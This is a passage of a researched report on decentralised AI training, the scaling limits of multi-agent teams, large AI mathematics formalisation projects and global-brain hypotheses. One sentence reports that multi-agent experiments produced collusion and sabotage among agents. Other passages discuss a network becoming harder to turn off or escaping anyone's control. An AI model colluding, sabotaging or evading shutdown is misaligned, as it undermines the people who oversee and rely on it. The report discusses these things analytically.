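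From these results, Epoch AI estimates that using eight workers instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. Extending the same trend to 10,000 workers gives a factor of about 6. Ten thousand machines would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in one place, which is still far more than a single machine could. The factor for eight workers may be too high for large models, since the 2.4-billion-parameter results alone give about 1.25. The estimate for 10,000 workers is much less certain, because the experiments used at most eight.

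### Decentralised runs up to December 2026

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using DiLoCo. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported a much larger run, which used SparseLoCo, in *Covenant-72B*. That July, Avraham and colleagues described another run, Pluralis-8B, which used software called Agora.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
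| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Outside participants at once | up to 14 | up to 20 | about 60 |
| Participants in total | not given | at least 70 | 330 machines |
| Typical equipment | eight H100 chips | eight B200 chips | one consumer graphics card |
| Who could join | approved participants | anyone with the equipment | anyone with the equipment |

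INTELLECT-1's participants computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 82 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, which kept their chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues say participants' connections were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds are too slow for the 70 seconds. By the calculation above, each message was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The timing would fit if the limits were in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast. In that case, the run needed connections of several gigabits per second and does not show that home broadband is enough.

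Covenant-72B answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, scored 65.6 per cent but did better on five of the other six tests. Covenant-72B was trained with a little over half as much compute, so spreading the work across a network did not severely reduce its efficiency. However, the two models were trained on different text, and by 2026 Llama 2 was a very old model to compare against.

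More pooled compute does not guarantee a better model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the decentralised project Psyche, was trained with roughly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. It got 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

Open participation also requires a defence against bad contributions. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator tested a sample of the submitted updates by measuring whether they reduced the model's loss. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text they had been assigned, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted about 17. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, recorded contributors' rewards.

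Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular picture of a network of home computers. More than half of the outside machines had a gaming card, an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. During the 40-day run, outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. One mass departure disturbed the training loss, which recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100 chips.

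The network was tiny by commercial standards, with a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, equal to about 40 H100s. Pluralis supplied every machine for the first and last stages, which accounted for 30 per cent of that speed, and four machines for each stage in between. Outside machines needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbps, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

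The evidence on quality is also limited. Pluralis-8B's loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on reliable machines in one place. The reference run stopped at 27,000 of 60,000 steps and used the same restricted layers and partial averaging. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the compression affected quality.

### Training across one company's data centres

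Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, trains one model across several data centres. In the original DiLoCo, every worker had to finish its inner steps before the next round could begin. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A separate program collects updates from whichever learners are ready and waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, then sends out new parameters while training continues.

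In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two generations of chips running at different speeds. When the program accepted updates as soon as one learner was ready, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief wait raised it to 37.0 without leaving any learner idle.

The same researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. The chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work with eight learners, compared with 58 per cent in ordinary training, even when the ordinary training used software that could carry on without the failed chips. Models with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on tests whichever way they were trained.

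Google DeepMind used a new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have been over the same links. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 per cent for ordinary training. This is good evidence that a company can combine distant sites without building a special network. It is much weaker evidence that volunteers could do the same, because Google owned and controlled every chip.

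A company that builds a special network may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of new fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to compute, after which the sites would exchange full gradients in about 0.22 seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centres.

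The cable in that plan would carry 6 million gigabits per second. Over an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, computers could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters. Distance therefore severely limits all developers except the richest, for whom it is a modest expense.

### The latency limit on very large runs

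Better cables cannot remove every delay. A model in training processes text one layer at a time, forwards and then backwards, and each update must finish before the next starts. In the largest runs, chips share the arithmetic within each layer and must exchange results after each large matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes two such multiplications per layer in each direction, so an update takes at least 4 × *n* × *t* seconds, where *n* is the number of layers and *t* is the delay for each exchange.

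A model with *N* parameters needs about 20*N* tokens of text, and therefore 20*N*/*B* updates if each batch has *B* tokens. If training must finish within *T* seconds, the largest possible model is:

N = T × B / (80 × n × t)

If training lasts three months, with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the model can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 20,000 times as much as training GPT-6 Astra took. Training would become less efficient well before that limit. Epoch AI estimates that above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating.

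Larger batches relax both limits, because the model then needs fewer updates. Under a more optimistic estimate of how large batches can become, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The 23-site plan depends on large batches, of 1.1 billion tokens each. Neither limit has held back any model released by December 2026.

Data sent over the internet takes at least 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 kilometres of fibre. With that delay, the same formula limits the largest model to only about 66 billion parameters, and its training would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Decentralised projects avoid this limit by keeping the arithmetic within each layer on one machine or in one building, so latency matters only between stages or once per round.

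### Whether pooled computers could catch up

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much compute as decentralised ones. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

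The largest decentralised runs have since grown more slowly than that. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed about 15 months earlier. This is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than the long-run trend for frontier models.

How far decentralised training lags behind depends on which models it is compared with. GPT-6 Astra used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 210 times Covenant-72B's compute. If decentralised training compute grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.8 years, around the beginning of 2028. At 5-fold a year, it would take 3.3 years, until mid-2029.

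A decentralised run of 10²⁶ FLOP would probably still produce a weaker model than Anthropic's. By Epoch AI's rule, a run with 20 participants needs about 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same quality, which would widen the gap to nearly 400-fold. SparseLoCo's small tests suggest a lower penalty. Anthropic also has unpublished methods and data that produce a better model from the same compute, and it will have improved them by the time anyone else catches up.

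Bandwidth may not be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce the bandwidth it needed. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, trained with about 64 times as much compute, over the same connections. Sending data while the chips keep working would allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these methods would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although nobody has tested the full combination at that scale.

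Finding enough chips looks harder. One useful comparison is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is around 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B but a fifth of 10²⁶. Real training would achieve less, because chips rarely reach their full speed and training requires more communication between computers than Folding@home's jobs do.

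People bought machines to run Bitcoin, a digital currency, because its network reliably pays them. Epoch AI values these machines and their buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Bitcoin's machines could not train a model, because their chips perform only the calculation that the currency requires. No training network yet offers payment comparable to Bitcoin's.

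From these two measures, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold in the coming years, but that their training runs are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. The slower growth since INTELLECT-1 supports that forecast, as does the ownership of the chips. Although no single site holds more than a small fraction of the world's AI computing power, a few large companies own much of it, and they can use it more efficiently in their own data centres than by lending it to a public network.

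Reinforcement learning could make pooling computers easier. Much of the work is generating separate attempts at a problem, and machines can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a new one downloads. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. But the project started from QwQ-32B, a model Alibaba had already trained. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster.

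## Combining many AI agents into a more capable group

A group of AI agents can outperform a single agent when the work splits into separate parts and a reliable check picks out the good results. When each step depends on the one before, a group often does worse than a single agent with the same compute. Running a group takes far less bandwidth than training a model across a network, because agents mostly exchange text and files instead of billions of parameters.

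### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

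A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person could do more than four years of thinking in four hours. A large company is a collective intelligence, but it falls well short of a collective superintelligence. People differ from chimpanzees in the quality of their intelligence, since no number of chimpanzees could write a mathematical proof together. Bostrom thought that collectives do best on problems whose parts the members can solve in parallel and verify independently. He also argued that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

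Running many copies of one trained model is the easiest way to get more work from extra hardware. The developer pays for training once, and every copy starts with all the model's skills. By the earlier estimate, the chips that train a human-level model could run more than 100,000 copies of it. Making one copy faster is harder, because a language model writes one token after another, and spreading it over more chips stops helping once the chips spend most of their time exchanging data. Making it smarter takes a new training run or a better method, and neither is certain to work.

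According to *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), AI groups also have some advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. Copies of the same model may be less likely to work against each other, but they share the same blind spots.

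### What limits the gain from more agents

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the part of a job that has to be done in sequence limits the benefit of adding processors. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* agents, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 95 hours of that work can be split among many agents. A hundred agents finish the split work in 0.95 hours, but the rest still takes five hours. The whole job takes 5.95 hours, so the group is about 17 times as fast as one agent.

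| Share that can be divided | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

Amdahl's law limits how much parallel work can speed up one job of fixed size. A company with a thousand agents can avoid this limit by giving them a thousand unrelated jobs. This is useful, but it does not make the group better at a single hard problem.

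The formula also leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. If each agent in the 100-hour example adds three minutes of coordination to the job, the fastest group has about 44 agents and takes 9.4 hours. A hundred agents would take 11 hours, and a thousand would take 55. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, similarly argues that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

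*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured coordination overhead in teams of AI agents that built applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams it rose again, and the team's total use continued to rise. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a larger team could still be worth the money.

Agents can also work on the same question separately and vote on the answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, each agent is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of 11 agents is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 agents about 98 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

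Copies of one model do not make independent errors, because they learned from the same text by the same methods. Suppose that every copy gives the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, and each copy is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. A single copy is right 60 per cent of the time overall, and voting cannot raise that above 80 per cent, however many copies vote. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each copy has a 40 per cent chance of being right on a question, a majority vote of 101 copies has about a 2 per cent chance.

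Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. If the errors of *n* equally accurate estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging them helps as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent estimators, and no number of copies is worth more than ten.

A reliable checker is much better than a vote for choosing among agents' answers, as with the repeated attempts at software faults described earlier. If one agent in a hundred finds the right answer, that answer loses the vote, but a checker can pick it out.

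### A controlled comparison of agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They left one discontinued model out of two of the sets, which gave 260 combinations. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

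The teams differed in how they communicated. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams had both a lead agent and some direct discussion among agents.

The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

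| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The agents could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time, while a single agent worked through them in turn and covered less.

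All four kinds of team did badly at Minecraft planning, where each action changes what the next one should be. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up much of the team's budget.

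Teams without a central check also let more mistakes through. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and got a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors measure extra work, not how often teams failed. Teams typically failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could complete more than 45 per cent of the tasks. This suggests that teams help less as models improve, but six kinds of task are too few to be sure. Teams gained most on financial analysis and web research, where single agents scored only about a third. Those two tasks are also easy to divide, which may partly explain the threshold.

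Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. They used samples of just 20 for some tasks, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

Equal compute budgets make this a fair test of whether dividing up the work helps. Hardware growth is a different case, because more chips would give a team extra compute instead of splitting a fixed amount among its agents. A team that wastes half its compute can still outperform a single agent if it has ten times the budget.

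### Large mathematics projects in 2026

The largest agent teams with published results have worked on mathematics, often formalising proofs. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how Anthropic had repeated the Fermat formalisation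 with a much larger team.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | about a seventh as much | 43.1 million lines |
| Given at the start | the theorem and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, definitions and 47 proved lemmas | a blueprint of the proof |
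| Human direction during the run | occasional priorities from one researcher | none | continuing direction by staff |
| Automatic check | Lean and two outside checkers | Lean and a grading program | Lean |

In the first Fermat run, the researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the agents only light direction, through occasional messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked one another's statements before any agent tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. These checks mattered because Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but not whether the statement is useful or means what its author intended.

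The agents relied heavily on a system that people had designed. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that records which statements each theorem depends on and which still need proofs. Agents could also search it in ordinary language for results to reuse, as DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, explains.

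Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files. Once the agents had agreed on the statement of a lemma (an intermediate theorem), one agent could prove it while another used it in a later proof. The agents could therefore do in parallel some work that mathematicians had originally done in sequence. This reduces the sequential share of the job, which under Amdahl's law limits how much adding agents can speed it up. The method only works if somebody already knows a good way to prove the theorem.

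Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code himself and confirmed that it passed the checks. In *FLT* (2026), on his Xena blog, he wrote that the proof follows the early literature and adds no new mathematics. He valued it as evidence that AI can now formalise thousands of pages of published work. The project is therefore strong evidence that a team of agents can complete a huge, well-specified job, but much weaker evidence that a team can have ideas its members could not have alone.

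The second Fermat run replaced Prove2Me with ordinary tools. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, and no researcher steered the team. A classifier checked every command before it ran.

This run was about nine times as fast as the first, but most of the speed-up probably did not come from having more agents. The team used a third as many output tokens, about 2 billion instead of 6 billion, which could be due to the newer model, the list of milestones or the lemmas carried over from the first run. The run also produced about three times as many tokens an hour, though it had more than ten times as many agents.

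Axiom's project had much more human involvement. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint they gave the agents. The project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

The agents had to do more than translate the published proof, because it had problems. Axiom resolved 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most serious in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, that repair involved a new theorem and help from Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the original proof. Lean could show that a step failed, but finding another way to prove it took both AI and human knowledge.

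A university team working towards the same classification found that its system, FormaTheoria, ran 4.2 times as fast when it did independent tasks in parallel, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Changes that could affect the whole project still happened one at a time, and the system passed doubtful points to people. By Amdahl's law, a 4.2-fold speed-up means that at most 24 per cent of the work was sequential. If the share was that high, adding more agents would not make the system much faster.

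OpenAI has used an even larger team on a problem that was still open. In September the company said that 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, the existence and smoothness of solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians outside OpenAI were due to review the paper, TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, the agents then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If the proof holds up, it is better evidence of new ability than the Fermat project, because the agents had no finished proof to follow. A single success cannot show how much the result depended on having 10,000 agents instead of 100, or one agent with more time.

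Agents can produce many checked results without making progress on a problem. In November 2026 the design-tool company Brilliant set agents to work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that after about 20 hours, 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas that passed Lean's checks. Maier saw no sign that the lemmas had brought an answer closer. Twenty hours is a short trial, but Lean checks only whether a lemma's proof is correct, not whether the lemma helps answer the question.

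### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it on its own. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. In a "patchwork AGI", each agent would do what it is good at and delegate the rest, or buy help from other agents.

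The case for combining agents starts from the uneven abilities of AI models, which may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software that guides them, so one agent's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, which gives businesses a reason to buy cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards let these specialists find and pass work to one another.

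A group of agents could gain general ability slowly as more agents joined, or suddenly when someone introduced a better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think this could also happen without a central coordinator. They allow for a weaker version of the scenario in which people do narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything.

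Kim and colleagues' financial tasks closely resemble an example in the DeepMind paper, in which one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the report. Teams did much better than single agents on Kim and colleagues' tasks. But every team design had the same tools as the single agent, which could already complete about a third of the tasks. The teams gained mainly by searching more widely, and the result does not show that they combined skills that individual members lacked.

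The Fermat project also fits collective intelligence better than patchwork AGI, because its agents ran the same general-purpose model. Using a team of agents clearly saved time. At 50 tokens a second, for example, one copy would need nearly four years to write 6 billion tokens. It is still unknown whether a single copy could eventually have finished the proof, given the same record of what remained to be done.

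Kim and colleagues measured the coordination overhead of centralised teams at 285 per cent of a single agent's work, which weakens the economic argument for specialists. If all of that overhead were extra cost, specialists would have to cost about a quarter as much as a general model for the same work to break even. Saving money would be easier on long tasks that need few handovers.

A market of agents would also depend on the kind of cooperation that current agents handle worst. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and response, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The experiments also produced collusion and sabotage. In the successful Fermat runs, all the agents had one goal and a shared task list,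 which avoided much of this difficulty.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no single member can solve, across enough fields to count as general. That test needs a control for compute, because a thousand copies will usually get through more work than one copy can in the same time. Convincing confirmation would have four parts:

1. No member passes a broad test of human abilities alone, even with the same tools and total compute as the network.
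2. The network passes that test on new tasks from many unrelated fields, including fields where no program can grade the answers.
3. The agents decide how to divide the work, and people do at most narrow jobs.
4. The network fails the test when its agents can no longer delegate to one another.

None of the mathematics projects meets all four conditions, because each worked in a single field where Lean could check the steps. If one model passed the broad test alone before any network did, the hypothesis would be wrong about which comes first, even if networks of such models later surpassed it. To become a collective superintelligence, a patchwork AGI would have to go well beyond matching what people routinely do and far outperform the best human organisations across many fields.

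## Whether a network could become intelligent without being designed to

A network of ordinary computers is very unlikely to become a superintelligence by accident. Computers on the internet constantly adjust to one another, but this makes the network better at delivering data, not at solving problems. A network of AI agents is a harder case because developers have already trained the agents to reason, so only the way they work together would have to arise unplanned.

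### The case for an unplanned mind

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether the internet could become a "virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He thought it at least conceivable that a system on the web could accumulate computing power and everything else it needed for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and that it might become superintelligent as soon as that ingredient arrived. This is the strongest form of the claim because it does not rely on connections alone. It resembles the hardware overhang argument, with the internet as the stock of unused hardware. But if the missing ingredient were a new learning algorithm that somebody wrote, the result would be at least partly designed.

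A milder version counts the internet's users as part of the network. *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to the book, reports that Bostrom saw this whole system as one possible route to a superintelligent network of people. It already contains billions of intelligent people, so the open question is whether they could ever form one intellect.

Some scientists have compared the internet with the brain by counting parts. Slate's *Will the Internet become self-aware?* (2014) reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch multiplied several billion computers by hundreds of millions of transistors in each to get about 10¹⁸ transistors. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Koch concluded that the internet could in principle be conscious, though he acknowledged that its wiring is very different from a brain's.

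The number of transistors in a network is very weak evidence about whether it could become intelligent, because the number would be the same if the computers were not connected. About 4,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have as many transistors as the human brain has synapses by Koch's estimate, even when the chips are in storage and switched off.

The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski made a better comparison between the internet and the brain, based on how their parts communicate. When the internet was 37 years old, he estimated that its communication capacity was approaching that of the cerebral cortex, the brain's heavily folded outer layer, and that it held a comparable amount of data. Both systems also send information through hubs. In the cortex, the chance that any two neurons are directly connected is less than one in a million, so most signals between distant neurons must pass through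 others. Sejnowski asked whether the internet might become self-aware, or already be self-aware, but did not claim that it was. He noted that it answered only the questions people thought to ask.

In Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggested that intelligence might emerge from the internet because it is full of programs that search for patterns, respond to one another and adapt to people. He conceded that waiting for intelligence to emerge sounds like throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle, but argued that these programs make the internet different. Asked whether strong AI could come out of this, he answered, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else".

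Scharf also imagined such an AI emerging, evolving and swamping the internet in fractions of a second. That is too fast for a mind spread around the world, because parts 10,000 kilometres apart could exchange at most ten rounds of messages a second over fibre. An AI could evolve that quickly only inside one building or region.

### The global brain and the superorganism

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen developed the idea in the most detail in *The Global Superorganism* (2007). He described society as a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms, with the internet as its embryonic brain. He listed the jobs of a nervous system and argued that the network had begun to do most of them, including collecting, carrying, storing and interpreting information. The harder jobs of learning new associations and deciding what to do remained.

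Heylighen proposed that the web could learn by a rule based on Hebb's rule from neuroscience, which holds that a connection between two neurons strengthens when one fires soon after the other. A link between two web pages would strengthen whenever someone read one page soon after the other, and weaken if few people did. Software could then follow the strongest links from several starting points at once. In a prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office".

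He pointed to Google's PageRank and collaborative filtering as examples of deciding. PageRank rates a page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. Collaborative filtering recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked.

Heylighen's rule would give the web a real learning process, but somebody would have to program it. As he acknowledged, authors still made links by hand in 2007. The web would learn only which pages people read together, so the ideas on those pages would still come from their authors. Heylighen later defined the global brain as the distributed intelligence of "all human and technological agents" that interact over the internet, which makes human thought a large part of it by definition. A 1995 paper listed in Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism and faced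 serious obstacles to becoming one.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to make the idea testable in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, written around the time of the 2008 financial crash. He treated the world's connected computers as one machine that might pass through four levels, and made a prediction for each.

| Level | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | It keeps growing, and its energy use per kilogram approaches that of living things |
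| Autonomous | Its traffic shows more self-regulation and more patterns that look alike at every scale |
| Autonomous and smart | It learns more languages, answers more questions, handles more money and becomes harder to turn off |
| Autonomous and conscious | It develops a map of itself that helps control its behaviour |

Kelly suspected that the machine had reached the second level and was entering the third. As evidence of autonomy, he cited the change from telephone traffic, which clusters around an average, to internet traffic, which has huge bursts much more often. A simpler explanation for the bursts is that people send files of very different sizes, from short messages to long videos. People's sleep also explains the daily rise and fall in traffic.

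Kelly's predictions for the smart level have largely come true. They would also have come true if technology companies had simply kept improving their products, so they can't be used to tell a superorganism from a successful industry. Kelly wrote that the network was seeking energy, money and clever employees, but managers at Google and Amazon were deciding to seek them.

On the conscious level, Kelly mentioned a 2002 analysis of about 300 million packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. The researchers could not explain about 5 per cent of the malformed packets. Kelly suggested that some of these might be signals the network had created itself, though he did not claim that it was conscious. Unidentified software faults are a much more likely cause.

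### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, updated the idea for a world with capable AI. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system. This can be a superintelligence or a "savant", which far exceeds people in some ways and falls short in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
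3. People become "dynamical nodes" of that system, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. She counts anyone who uses social media on a phone as a node, so a brain implant is not necessary.

Schneider considers the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes already true. She counts current language models as savants because they can write ten pages in seconds but also invent facts. In January 2025, she expected the premise about a global brain to come true within five to ten years if trends continued. She thought it might already be true, but that this would be hard to establish because governments may run secret systems and networks overlap. One app can serve several networks at once, so even specialists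 may be unable to tell where a given system begins and ends.

Older accounts of the global brain tended to be utopian and to treat the whole internet as a single self-aware system. Schneider doesn't claim that the whole internet would be hyperintelligent or that a global brain would have feelings. The largest difference is that Heylighen hoped intelligence would arise from links between documents, whereas Schneider's network includes AI systems that are capable before anyone connects them.

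Her conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because all four premises can be true without any mind arising unplanned. Under her definition, a global brain either sets and pursues its own goals or is "leashed in", meaning that an organisation controls it. If Google joined its search engine, email and maps through one very capable model, the result could meet the definition even though Google had planned it.

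Schneider does think an autonomous version could develop, because services from competing companies might interact in ways that none of them foresaw or could control. One of her examples is an OpenAI experiment in which AI hide-and-seek players learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. Nobody had told them to do this, but OpenAI was training them with a reward for winning, so the experiment does not show that surprising strategies can appear without training.

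### What the network would learn from

Training changes a model's connections in useful directions. Experience does the same in a brain by strengthening some synapses and weakening others, and chemical signals linked to reward affect which changes last. Evolution shaped the brain's initial wiring.

The physicist Sean Carroll's main objection to the idea that the internet could become conscious was that he saw nothing like natural selection "coaxing the Internet into consciousness", as Science 2.0 quotes him. The objection applies equally to intelligence.

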